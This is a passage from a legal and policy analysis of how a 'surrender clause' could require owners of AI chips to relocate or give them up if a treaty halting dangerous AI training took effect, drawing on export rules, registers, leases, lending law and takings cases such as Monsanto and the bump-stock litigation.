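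The exporter usually keeps control of the goods throughout. Tools must stay under the effective control of the exporter or its employees, and a company that sends equipment to an exhibition must keep title to it. The duty to return the goods therefore falls on an American company that can collect its own property. This would suit an American cloud provider that installed its own servers in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian firm that had bought them. The November data-centre control does not allow licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise, so a company could not avoid it by calling the shipment temporary.

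The rules on spare parts are closer to a surrender clause in that the foreign customer must give up something it owns. Section 740.10 allows a company to replace a defective part abroad without a new licence, but the old part must be destroyed or returned to the supplier. The customer has little reason to refuse, because it gets a working part in exchange for a broken one. An AI chip would still be valuable when a halt began, so its owner would probably want to keep it. But a similar rule could be used for chips that fail in normal service. If owners could get a replacement only by returning the old chip, BIS would have fewer supposedly broken chips to account for during a halt.

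### Supercomputers and their safeguard plans

In the 1980s the United States and Japan made almost all of the world's supercomputers and agreed to coordinate their export controls. Both worried that buyers might use the machines to design nuclear weapons or missiles. Exports to less trusted destinations were approved only with a safeguard plan that set out who could use the machine, for what purpose and under whose supervision.

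In an early case, India sought a Cray supercomputer, officially to forecast the monsoon. The United States approved a less powerful model than India had requested, and the sale went ahead in the late 1980s with safeguards to prevent the machine's use in weapons work.

By the mid-1990s, the Commerce Department had a standard set of conditions for such exports. The buyer could use the computer only for approved purposes and could not resell or substantially upgrade it without permission. The buyer also had to control physical access and keep logs of how people used the machine. American officials or the exporter's staff could inspect both the computer and its records.

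These conditions governed a powerful computer in its owner's building for years after the sale, as the MIRI treaty would govern large data centres. The standard list does not appear to have included a duty to return the machine. It relied on supervision, and the supplier had some influence because the machines needed regular specialist maintenance.

AI servers are much harder to supervise this way. There were few supercomputers, each at a known address, and an exporter could afford to send staff to visit them. The owner of an AI server can carry it out of a building and find a technician almost anywhere. The old supercomputer plans are therefore a better precedent for monitoring a large data centre than for monitoring eight servers in a back room. With so few servers, moving them to a supervised site would probably be cheaper than sending inspectors.

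### Could BIS add the clause without Congress?

BIS has a reasonable argument that a licence could require a chip's return. The Act lets BIS attach conditions to licences and, as the Federal Register notice states, take "any other action necessary" that the law does not otherwise prohibit. One of the Act's stated purposes is to restrict exports where necessary to fulfil the country's declared international obligations. A treaty to halt dangerous AI development would create such an obligation, so a condition triggered by the treaty's entry into force would suit the Act better than one triggered by a general worry about AI. BIS could also act quickly, because the Act exempts its rules from the usual requirements for public notice and comment.

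The argument against a surrender condition is that the Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and keeping a server in the same room, with the same owner and use, is none of these. BIS normally stops goods from moving, whereas a surrender clause would compel an owner to move them. A court might accept surrender as a condition the buyer agreed to in return for a licence, but would be much less likely to accept a rule that imposed it on chips already sold.

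The November rule has raised a similar dispute. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule, because BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was outside the regulations, and because BIS supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law.

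A surrender clause would have one advantage in such a dispute, because it concerns the hardware itself, whose export BIS undoubtedly regulates. But BIS would be asking for much more than a new licence application. Since 2024, courts have also had to decide what a statute means without deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. BIS could still probably include a relocation duty in new licences if the buyer agreed to it in writing. A clause that covered sales needing no licence, or transferred title to the government, would be much safer legally if an Act of Congress authorised it.

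### Whether surrender would count as a fee

The Act forbids BIS from charging a fee for the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in connection with their export licences. Critics argued that this was an illegal fee or an export tax, though a defender could answer that the companies had volunteered to pay. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation putting the arrangement into effect.

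The government then found another way to collect money from chip sales to China, without formally charging for a licence. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would receive 25% of H200 sales to China, and in January he imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. Mondaq describes the tariff as essentially carrying out that announcement. The tariff covers chips in two narrow performance ranges, which match the H200 and the MI325X, and exempts chips for uses such as American data centres. Because the January rule requires testing in the United States before export, chips made in Taiwan must enter the country on their way to China, and the importer pays the tariff when they arrive.

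A court could reasonably ask whether making a buyer promise a $30,000 chip to the government without compensation amounts to charging a fee for the licence. Surrender is not obviously a fee, because the government would not be charging for its work on the application and the event that triggers surrender might never occur. The objection would be weaker if the government paid for surrendered chips. Requiring relocation is easier to defend because the owner keeps the chip.

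### A sample condition

A condition for the sale to the Malaysian firm might contain the following illustrative terms. They use relocation because it has more support in existing export rules.

| Draft term | Nearest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice.** The exporter shall give the buyer this condition in writing and obtain a signed acknowledgement before shipment. | Section 750.7 already provides for both steps. | Nothing. |
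| **Records.** The buyer shall report each chip's serial number and location to BIS every 90 days. | Supercomputer buyers kept logs and admitted inspectors. | Regular reports on individual chips. |
| **Resale.** No holder shall transfer a chip without BIS approval and the new holder's written acceptance of this condition. | BIS already controls in-country transfers where a licence is necessary. | Acceptance of a future duty to move the chip. |
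| **Trigger.** The duty to relocate begins when BIS publishes notice that a treaty limiting AI training has entered into force for the United States. | The November rule creates a new duty when a data centre changes its use of the chips. | A trigger outside the holder's control. |
| **Relocation.** Within 120 days, the holder shall deliver the chips to a monitored facility named in the licence. The holder keeps title and remote access for permitted uses. | Temporary exports must come back, and the AI Diffusion Rule limited where approved companies kept their chips. | A foreign owner moving chips that it has bought. |
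| **Costs.** The United States shall pay for transport and hosting. | No close precedent in export licensing. | Payment to a foreign owner under a licence. |
| **Duration.** This condition continues even if the chips later cease to need a licence. | None. Section 750.7 currently ends such conditions. | A change to the regulation. |
| **Breach.** A holder who does not comply violates the regulations and may lose access to US exports. | BIS can already impose these penalties. | Their use against an owner who simply keeps a chip. |

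The buyer would probably find the trigger the hardest term to accept. Under the November rule, a data centre can avoid needing a new licence by turning away certain customers, but the Malaysian firm could do nothing to stop an American treaty from taking effect, and its own government might not have joined. If the licence named a facility in Malaysia, the firm would at least avoid shipping its servers overseas, but the Malaysian government would have to let inspectors in.

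BIS would also need a way to check whether the firm had complied. The proposed Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms on chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes them as untested and potentially infeasible. Without such mechanisms, BIS would have to rely on the firm's reports and on inspections. If the firm kept its servers anyway, BIS could fine it and block its future purchases, but an export licence gives American officials no power to enter a building in Malaysia and take the servers.

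## How could the duty be attached to chips sold and kept at home?

If the American company keeps its 64 chips at home, officials with a court order can enter the building and collect the servers. But the company needs no export licence to run them there, so the government would have to attach the surrender clause to something else, such as a sales contract, a lease, a public register of chips or a licence to operate a cluster.

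These routes differ most when a chip changes owners. Suppose the company sells two of its eight servers to a neighbouring firm that owns no other AI chips.

| Route | Whom it binds | After the company sells two servers | Chips sold before the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales contract | The first buyer | The neighbour owes nothing unless it made its own promise. | Not covered |
| Lease | The company, as lessee | The company had no title to sell, so the owner can usually reclaim the servers. | Not covered, unless their owners sell them to a lessor |
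| Register with transfer approval | Whoever holds the chip | The neighbour accepts the duty before officials approve the sale. | Covered, if the law makes existing owners register |
| Operating licence | Whoever runs a large enough cluster | The neighbour owes nothing, because 16 chips do not exceed the MIRI threshold. | Covered, if they are in a licensed cluster |

### A promise in the sales contract

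A sales contract would be the easiest route to set up, but it might not bind the company that ends up with the chips. Nvidia's chips usually pass through a server maker and often a distributor, and each would have to obtain a promise to surrender the chips from the next buyer. If the distributor forgot, its supplier could sue it for breach of contract, but the company would have promised nothing. Lawyers call the need for a direct agreement privity.

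Sellers have tried to use patent law to get around privity. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use each one only once and then give it to nobody but Lexmark. Other firms bought the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them, and Lexmark sued for patent infringement. The deal resembled a surrender clause because customers paid less in return for a promise about where the cartridge would end up.

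The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), holding that a company's patent rights in an item end when it sells the item, whatever restrictions it tries to impose. This rule, called patent exhaustion, also applies to sales abroad. Lexmark might still have enforced the promise against its own customers under contract law, but it could not use its patents against the refillers.

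The Court based its decision partly on a much older rule against restrictions on resale. Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) explains that the rule generally voids such a restriction when the seller has transferred its entire interest in the item. The Court gave the example of used cars, which a garage can repair and resell without worrying that the maker of some part will sue. Sellers can still restrict buyers only through contract law, which Rantanen notes is subject to privity and public policy limits.

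A surrender clause would let owners resell their chips, so courts might object to it less than to Lexmark's terms. Still, someone who buys a used server might not know that it carries the obligation. The Court wanted to spare buyers this kind of "legal cloud on title", as quoted in the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin*. But patent exhaustion restrains only sellers, so Congress could impose the duty on later owners by statute.

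A supplier could also attach the duty through its software licence. Chips need drivers, which Nvidia licenses rather than sells, and since 2017 its licence for gaming-card drivers has barred most use in data centres. A supplier could likewise license drivers only to holders who accept a surrender clause. This would also bind later owners, who would need the drivers as much as the first buyer did, but a firm that meant to defy a halt would probably keep using the copy it already had.

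A contract is a weak way to recover a chip, even from the first buyer. Courts usually award money for a broken promise and order delivery only when the goods are unique or very hard to replace. The supplier would also have little reason to sue a good customer, so the contract should name the government as a party that can enforce it.

### Leasing the chips instead

If the company leased its servers instead of buying them, the owner could reserve a right to recall them during a halt, much as the American government once kept title to reactor fuel. The owner could normally still recall the servers even if the company sold them to the neighbour.

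But the lease would have to be genuine. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, commercial rules that the states have adopted with small variations, a seller who delivers goods but keeps title until the buyer pays has only a lender's claim on them. The same applies to a lease that the customer cannot cancel and that either lasts for the rest of the goods' useful life or lets the customer buy them at the end for a token price. AI chips are useful for only a few years, so a five-year lease could easily fail this test. The lessor would then have to compete with the customer's other lenders. A two-year lease that required the customer to return the servers would be safer.

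A government that wanted to own every new chip would also need an enormous budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that annual spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026. A supplier or finance company could own the chips instead. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing power from cloud providers, so they have few chips to surrender, while the cloud providers have a great many. A lease to the final user would not oblige the owner to surrender its chips, so the government would still have to impose that duty on the owner.

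### A register that follows each chip

A register would record who holds each chip. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, assessed an American version in which manufacturers would register high-end chips when they made them and owners would report later transfers to BIS. The group thought registration at manufacture would be fairly simple to enforce, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market and officials would need to work with only two or three vendors. It was more doubtful about funding, because the President could order BIS to set up the register, but BIS was already short of money and only Congress could provide more.

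The two or three vendors are the companies that sell chips to others, but Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. A little under 40% of total computing capacity does not come from Nvidia, and Epoch AI attributes much of that share to these two companies. A register therefore has to include chips that never go on general sale.

Reporting a transfer is also different from asking permission for it. If the company sold the servers to the neighbour and reported the sale afterwards, officials would know where the servers were, but the neighbour would not have accepted a duty to surrender them.

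Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a more demanding system called the Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States and its allies would give each advanced chip a unique identifier and track it in a registry from manufacture to destruction. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

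The next phase would add a chain of custody, which is a record of who is responsible for each chip. If somebody diverted a chip, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so every seller would have a reason to check its buyer. Inspectors would audit the records at random. Belfield argues that they would not need to see every chip, because a data centre capable of training a leading model needs so many that random checks would probably reveal the diversion. That argument is reasonable for large data centres but much less so for a clause that starts at 16 H100-equivalents, since random checks could easily miss three servers.

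Some supporters of a register propose that an international non-profit body run it and that buyer and seller both confirm each transfer. They also suggest that the manufacturer pay a deposit, perhaps 5% of a chip's price, which would be refunded to the registered owner over five years. At $40,000 a chip, our company would collect $25,600 a year for its 64 chips, and officials could look for any chips whose payments went unclaimed. This would encourage owners to keep the register accurate, but $400 a year per chip is too little to persuade an owner to surrender a working $40,000 chip.

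None of these plans requires owners to surrender chips, but Congress could attach that duty to registered chips, as it did with nuclear material. To enforce it, Congress could require government approval for each transfer. Federal law already requires such approval for machine guns. A buyer must wait for the government to approve the transfer and register the gun in the buyer's name, and possessing an unregistered machine gun is a crime.

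### What gun registers did for compliance

Canada and New Zealand both banned firearms that people already lawfully owned, only some of which had been registered. Their experience suggests that a register helps officials know where to look, but that registration alone does not lead owners to hand anything over.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. From July to December, it paid owners to hand in their weapons, and collected about 56,000 firearms at a cost of roughly NZ$100 million. Police had individual records of only about 14,000 military-style weapons, because the country had stopped registering ordinary rifles in 1983. Estimates of the number of firearms covered by the ban ranged from about 56,000 to 173,000. Without a full register, nobody could tell whether owners had handed in nearly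 all of them or only about a third. New Zealand opened a register for all firearms in 2023.

Canada banned about 1,500 firearm models in May 2020. Owners of AR-15 rifles had been required to register them, but Parliament had abolished registration for ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, and the government then destroyed most of the records. The Parliamentary Budget Officer therefore had to base a 2021 cost estimate on totals as far apart as 150,000 and 518,000 newly banned firearms. The government also kept extending the amnesty that let owners store their weapons while they waited for a compensation scheme. It had collected about 12,000 firearms from businesses by spring 2025. In a trial for individual owners in Cape Breton later that year, police hoped for 200 firearms and received 25.

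New Zealand offered money within months and set a firm deadline, while many Canadian owners, including those whose rifles police had on record, waited more than five years for an offer. This suggests that a chip register would achieve little unless the government had the money and the collection sites ready when the halt began. However, the two countries differed in much more than registration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a register.

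Owners may also refuse to register their chips if they expect them to be seized later. A 2013 New York law required owners of assault weapons to register them. By 2015 they had registered about 45,000, while a commonly cited industry estimate put the number in the state at around a million. That estimate is uncertain, but error in it is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

A chip register could avoid some of this resistance if manufacturers made the first entry, because the record would exist before the buyer had the chip. Companies also have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them, and few are as attached to their servers as some people are to their guns. Chips already in private hands would be harder to register, since their owners would have to come forward.

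### A licence to run a cluster

An operating licence avoids the need to trace every sale. The law would forbid anyone to run a cluster above a certain size without a licence, and the licence would contain the surrender clause. Like the 1912 radio law, this requirement could cover equipment that people already owned. Whether a government may require consent to surrender as a condition of a licence is a separate constitutional question.

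Licensing a few companies would cover most AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they accepted the clause for their American data centres, officials could concentrate on smaller owners. But the remaining 29% would amount to nearly six million H100-equivalents worldwide, based on Epoch's estimate that 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025.

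Resale is the weak point, because the company could sell its eight servers to four firms, two each, and none of the buyers would need a licence at the MIRI threshold. One of them could later buy a third server and pass the threshold without telling anyone. The company could also try to divide the servers among its own subsidiaries, so the law would have to count chips under common control together. Officials would depend on the operator to apply for a licence unless they had a register, which could let them notice when a holder's total passed 16 chips.

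### What American law required in 2026

A company that buys AI chips and keeps them in the United States does not appear to need a licence or registration to own them under federal or state law. The main federal rules on AI chips concern exports, and the proposed Chip Security Act is also meant to stop chips from being diverted abroad.

The federal government came closest to a domestic register in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to report the location and capacity of very large clusters. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, which is 6,000 times the size at which the MIRI treaty would start to cover a cluster. Belfield treated this reporting as a foundation for data centre audits, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

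In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of similarly large clusters to identify certain customers and be able to shut down those customers' computing, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI safety law he signed in 2025 applies to developers of the largest models rather than chip owners.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects the private ownership and use of computing equipment, and lets the state restrict them only where necessary for a compelling government interest. A state register or surrender clause would have to pass that test. A valid federal law would override the Act, which is one reason for Congress to create the duty rather than leaving it to the states.

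### When a lender has a claim on the chips

Many chip owners buy their chips with loans secured by the chips themselves. The cloud company CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion this way in 2023. If a borrower stops paying, the lender expects to seize the chips and sell them, but a surrender clause may require the borrower to give the same chips to the government.

Suppose our company still owes $1.2 million on its servers when a halt begins, and the servers are worth $1 million second-hand. If the government pays market value, the lender would normally receive the $1 million, and the company would lose its servers and still owe $200,000. If the government pays nothing, the lender would have a $1.2 million loan with no security. A lender who knew about the clause would probably charge more interest or lend less.

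Which claim ranks first depends on how the government created the duty:

- **Sales contract.** The lender would normally come first, because a promise to surrender the chips gives the government no property right in them.
- **Genuine lease.** The owner would come first, because the company could not offer its lender chips it did not own. If a court treated the lease as a disguised sale, priority would usually go to whoever had filed a public notice of their claim first. A lender who financed the purchase itself can move ahead of earlier claims by filing within 20 days of delivery.
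- **Register or operating licence.** Congress could set the order in the statute. It has often protected earlier lenders, and even a federal tax lien normally ranks behind a lender who filed before the tax authorities did.

Even if a law ranked the duty to surrender chips above a lender's claim on them, the government might still have to pay the lender. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a shipbuilder's contract let the government demand unfinished boats if the shipbuilder defaulted. Firms that had supplied materials held liens on the boats, which are legal claims that secured their unpaid bills. The shipbuilder defaulted, and the liens became worthless when the government took the boats. The Supreme Court ruled that the suppliers were entitled to compensation. The shipbuilder's advance consent did not remove the rights of creditors who had never agreed to it.

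Relocation causes less trouble because the company keeps title and the lender keeps its claim. If the company defaulted, the lender could take over the servers but would have to leave them in the monitored facility or sell them to someone who accepted the same restriction. The restriction would lower their resale price, so the lender's collateral would still lose some value.

Secured lending is also a useful model for drafters. If the company sold two servers to the neighbour without its lender's permission, the lender would generally keep its claim on them, because its public filing gives buyers notice of the claim. Under the same commercial rules, a claim can secure a promise to do something as well as a debt. A supplier or government could therefore file a claim that secures the duty to surrender the chip, which would bind later owners better than a contract alone. That claim would still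 rank behind those of most lenders who had filed earlier.

### Chips the clause would miss

A clause attached at sale would miss chips that companies build for themselves, chips below the performance threshold, and chips smuggled in or bought abroad. It would also miss chips sold before the clause took effect, which would be the largest of these groups for the first few years.

We can calculate the maximum share of total capacity that comes from chips sold before the clause takes effect. If total capacity is C at that point and grows by a factor g each year, it is C × g<sup>t</sup> after t years. The old chips provide at most C of this, and less as they break or owners retire them, so their share is at most g<sup>−t</sup>.

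Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times over a year, which is slower than in 2025, when Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled. New sales have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch, and if that rate holds, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. A value of 2.6 for g is therefore reasonable, though a slump in AI spending would lower it.

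| Years after the clause begins | Largest possible share of old chips if g = 2.6 | If g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 11% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The number of old chips may hardly have fallen after five years, even though these percentages make the problem appear to solve itself by then. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

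If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.6 times in 2026, a clause that began in January 2027 would miss about 52 million worldwide. Roughly 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, so about 37 million of these would be there. If officials later found 99.7% of the American chips, the remaining 0.3% would still come to about 110,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 100,000 that the world's largest data centre had in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

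Training a large model on chips spread among thousands of small owners would be much harder than in one data centre, because the chips lack fast connections to each other. But someone could buy the chips and bring them together, and even three unregistered servers would exceed the MIRI threshold. With a million H100-equivalents, less than 3% of the old American stock, a company could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Better training methods would also let developers do more with these old chips each year.

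If Congress waited until January 2028 and growth continued at the same rate, the number of chips sold worldwide without the clause would rise from about 52 million H100-equivalents to 135 million.

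## Does a buyer who knew the terms lose the right to compensation?

A buyer who knew about a surrender clause may lose the right to compensation, but knowledge alone is usually not enough. The government's defence is strongest when a valid, specific law limited the buyer's rights before the chip existed, and weakest when the government takes possession of a chip under a general emergency power.

Suppose the American company buys its eight servers after Congress passes a surrender clause, and they are worth $1 million second-hand when a halt begins. The government collects the servers and the company sues for their value. Government lawyers could reply with three different arguments, which judges and lawyers often treat as one because all three rely on the company having had notice of the clause.

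### Three reasons not to pay

Under the limited-title argument, the company's ownership never included the right to keep its servers during a halt, just as somebody who buys a field with a public footpath across it cannot claim compensation when people use the path. The limit would stay with the servers, so it would also bind the neighbouring firm that buys two of them, and probably a lender who accepted them as security after the clause became law.

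Under the expectation argument, the company owned this right but could not reasonably have counted on keeping it. This argument helps the government mainly when the government limits the use of property rather than taking possession of it.

The waiver argument is that the company had a claim to compensation and gave it up by signing the clause. A waiver binds only those who agree to it, so the neighbour and the lender would keep their claims unless they had signed too. The argument also depends on the government being allowed to ask for the waiver in return for a licence, which is not certain.

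### What the company could reasonably expect

Takings claims originally covered only government appropriations and physical invasions. In 1922 the Supreme Court extended them to the regulation of property (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The modern test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). It weighs economic impact, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. In that case, the city had refused to let a railway company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, and the Court found no taking.

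No formula combines the three factors. If relocation and limits on training cut the servers' value from $1 million to $700,000, the economic impact would probably be too small for a taking, since courts rarely find one when property loses less than half its value. A halt that treats all owners alike would help the government's case, but an order to move privately owned machines would weaken it. Notice bears mainly on the owner's expectations, which usually decide claims about regulation, according to *Of Windfalls and Property Rights*, a law review article.

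It is somewhat circular for a court to base compensation on what a buyer expected, because the buyer's expectation depends on whether courts award compensation. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 10% chance of a halt while the servers are worth about $1 million. If courts would refuse compensation, the clause costs the buyer $100,000 on average, and the price of the servers should fall by about that much. If courts would award compensation, buyers have no reason to pay less.

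A company that paid the lower price and still received $1 million would get a windfall. But when chips are scarce, a seller might not lower its price, and the company would then bear the risk without a discount.

### One company's data under three laws

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows how much a change in the law can alter what an owner may expect. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides for sale. Much of the data contained trade secrets, which the Court accepted as property. Congress changed the rules on using and disclosing the data in 1972 and 1978, so the Court considered the data in three groups, according to when Monsanto submitted them.

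| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said about trade secrets | Would using or disclosing them be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | The pesticide law made no promise of confidentiality. | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | EPA could not disclose them or use them to assess other companies' applications. | Yes, unless arbitration fully compensated Monsanto |
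| From October 1, 1978 | EPA could use them for other applications after ten years and disclose much of the data at any time. | No |

Monsanto kept submitting data and expanding its research after the 1978 change, which the Court treated as evidence that the company accepted the terms. Under the Court's general rule, no taking occurs if a company that knows the conditions voluntarily submits its data in exchange for the advantages of registration, and those conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

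A chip bought after a surrender clause takes effect is like the data Monsanto submitted after 1978, but one bought today is more like its pre-1972 data, because federal law neither promises owners that they can keep their chips nor warns them that they might have to give them up. Monsanto lost its claim over the pre-1972 data because pesticides had long attracted public concern and heavy regulation, so the company should have realised that disclosure was possible. Justice O'Connor disagreed and would have treated public disclosure of that data as a taking. Chip owners have a better argument than Monsanto did, because the main federal rules on AI chips concern exports.

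The government could not rely on *Monsanto* as easily if it took the servers themselves. Monsanto gave up secrecy but kept its own copies of the data, whereas a company that surrenders its servers can no longer use them. In *Horne*, the raisin case, the Court declined to apply *Monsanto* to a physical taking. The expectation argument is therefore much more useful for relocation than for surrender.

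### Rights that the government could end at any time

The limited-title argument succeeded in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), where an international agreement ended the disputed rights, as a treaty might under a surrender clause. President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iranian assets in November 1979, after Iranians took Americans hostage in Tehran. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, claimed that Iran owed it about $3.4 million for studying sites for a nuclear power plant. It obtained court orders, called attachments, that held Iranian banks' property to pay a future judgment.

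The firm could do this only because the Treasury had licensed such attachments, under rules that let it revoke any licence at any time. In January 1981 the United States agreed to cancel the attachments as part of the deal that freed the hostages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the firm had been "on notice of the contingent nature of its interest" and had no property interest in the attachments that would entitle it to compensation. It ruled the same way in a companion case, *Iran National Airlines Corp. v. Marschalk Co.* (1981). The Court left open whether the government might owe compensation for suspending the underlying claims against Iran.

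Supporters of a surrender clause could say that a chip buyer's right to keep the chip is also contingent. But Dames & Moore needed the government's permission to obtain any interest in Iran's frozen assets, whereas our company bought its servers from a private seller at the market price.

Import permits raise a similar difficulty. In *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. U.S.* (1993), the federal firearms agency, ATF, suspended permits to import assault rifles on March 21, 1989. Mitchell learned of this on March 31 but three days later signed an irrevocable letter of credit for rifles from Yugoslavia. Customs refused them entry. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most appeals about takings by the federal government, found no taking. Mitchell's expectation of selling the rifles in the United States came from permits that ATF had always been able to revoke.

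In 1994, President Bill Clinton banned arms imports from China, and ATF revoked permits it had already issued. The regulations allowed officials to revoke permits without notice. In *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Bryson (1996) held that importers might make business commitments on the assumption that their permits would last, but that this assumption was not a reasonable investment-backed expectation. Congress exempted from the ban shipments already in port, in transit or in certain warehouses.

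In these cases, the government had wide discretion about when to act, but the rules were precise about what the owner could lose. Drafters who want a flexible trigger could therefore give officials some choice about when a halt begins, as long as the clause clearly describes what happens to the chips.

The importers could also keep their rifles or sell them outside the United States. The permit cases therefore support suspending a company's licence to run its cluster better than they support collecting the servers. A suspension would leave the company with its property, and officials could lift it later, but they would still have to make sure nobody switched the servers on.

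### Bump stocks and a law that was already there

The litigation over bump stocks is closer to a surrender clause, because the government ordered people to give up equipment they had bought privately. A bump stock helps a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill 58 people in Las Vegas, ATF issued a rule in December 2018 that classified the devices as machine guns. Congress had banned private possession of most machine guns in 1986. Owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or leave them at an ATF office, and received no payment.

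In *McCutchen v. United States*, Judge Taranto (2021) rejected a claim for compensation by two owners of bump stocks. He held that the 1986 ban had always limited their title, so they never had a right to keep the devices. The ban was older than the bump stocks and described the forbidden devices by how they worked. The Federal Circuit had earlier held that "broad general legislation" did not limit a landowner's title merely by authorising an agency to regulate in future, and Taranto distinguished the ban from such legislation.

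A surrender clause could satisfy both parts of this reasoning if it applied only to chips made after it became law and defined them by performance. It could also allow for later changes to the performance threshold. Between 2008 and 2017, ATF issued ten letters saying that certain bump stocks were not machine guns, but its handbook warned that it could correct such classifications. Taranto held that the letters therefore gave owners no lasting property right.

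Suppose our company sells two of its servers to the neighbour, which then owns exactly 16 chips. A clause that applies above 16 H100-equivalents does not cover the neighbour. If the clause expressly lets officials lower the threshold to 8, the government can argue that the neighbour's title was subject to that change from the beginning. Without that term, the neighbour could reasonably answer that it had notice of a duty above 16 chips, but not of one above 8.

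The owners in *McCutchen* had accepted, for the purposes of their claim, that ATF's rule was valid. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns and struck down the rule. The decision showed that the 1986 law had never prohibited the owners' devices, but it did not overturn the idea that an earlier law can limit title. Taranto had also held that the owners' title was subject to any reasonable interpretation ATF might later adopt. Courts stopped deferring to agencies on unclear statutes in 2024, so it would be risky to rely on an official's broad reading of an old law to cover chips.

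*Cargill* let owners revive a similar case in the Court of Federal Claims, the trial court for most large money claims against the federal government. The government argued that it had not physically taken any bump stocks because its agents had not seized them. Judge Smith (2025) disagreed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, reasoning from *Horne* that a legal demand to destroy or hand over property can be a physical taking. By then the government had withdrawn its defence under the police power, which lets officials seize contraband and certain dangerous goods without payment.

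In a later ruling in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, Smith (2026) applied the same reasoning to Slide Fire, the company that invented modern bump stocks. Slide Fire said it had destroyed more than 85,000 of them and valued each at $350 to $1,200, which would put its loss between about $30 million and $102 million. A dealer had held 73,000 of the devices, but Smith had earlier ruled that Slide Fire still owned them. Likewise, if AI chips were leased, the claim for a surrendered chip's value would normally belong mainly to the lessor, not to the company using it.

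Smith also let Slide Fire seek the cost of destroying the devices. ATF would otherwise have had to bear that cost, so he treated it as a possible illegal exaction, meaning money the company had in effect paid the government without lawfully owing it. A chip owner could try the same argument to recover the cost of moving its servers, but only if a court found the order unlawful.

The rulings give owners only limited support. Smith decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue, and other judges do not have to follow him. In *Lane v. United States* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let a bump-stock owner's takings claim go ahead. But another federal court found that a state ban was not a taking, according to the legal commentary *CFC Govt Ordering Destruction of Bump Stocks Could Be a Physical Taking* (2026).

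A halt would also test the police-power defence that the government dropped in Smith's court. Government lawyers would presumably argue that unmonitored chips are dangerous and that the government may therefore remove them without paying. Taranto declined to decide the limits of this power, partly because almost any seizure for a public purpose could count as a use of it. If the power always excused payment, the government would rarely have to compensate owners under the Takings Clause. Congress may have wanted to avoid a similar dispute in 1986, when it let people keep machine guns they already lawfully owned. Smith thinks it did so partly to avoid a large compensation bill.

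### A radio station that accepted a licence

The case that best supports waiver concerns a radio station in Homewood, Illinois, that was already broadcasting before Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927. A mortgage company and a Chicago ballroom ran it together and had spent more than $100,000 on the station and its business. In 1928 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew their licence because too many stations were interfering with one another. It had no complaint about how they ran theirs. The owners asked for compensation and thought the surviving stations should pay it.

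In *American Bond & Mortgage Co. v. United States*, Judge Evans (1931) ruled that a radio station's owners could not accept a licence for its benefits and later assert rights they had given up to get it. The licence was temporary, the Federal Radio Commission could revoke it, and the Radio Act of 1927 required applicants to sign a waiver of frequency claims. Evans added that the owners would have lost even without accepting a licence, because anyone investing in broadcasting was subject to reasonable regulation.

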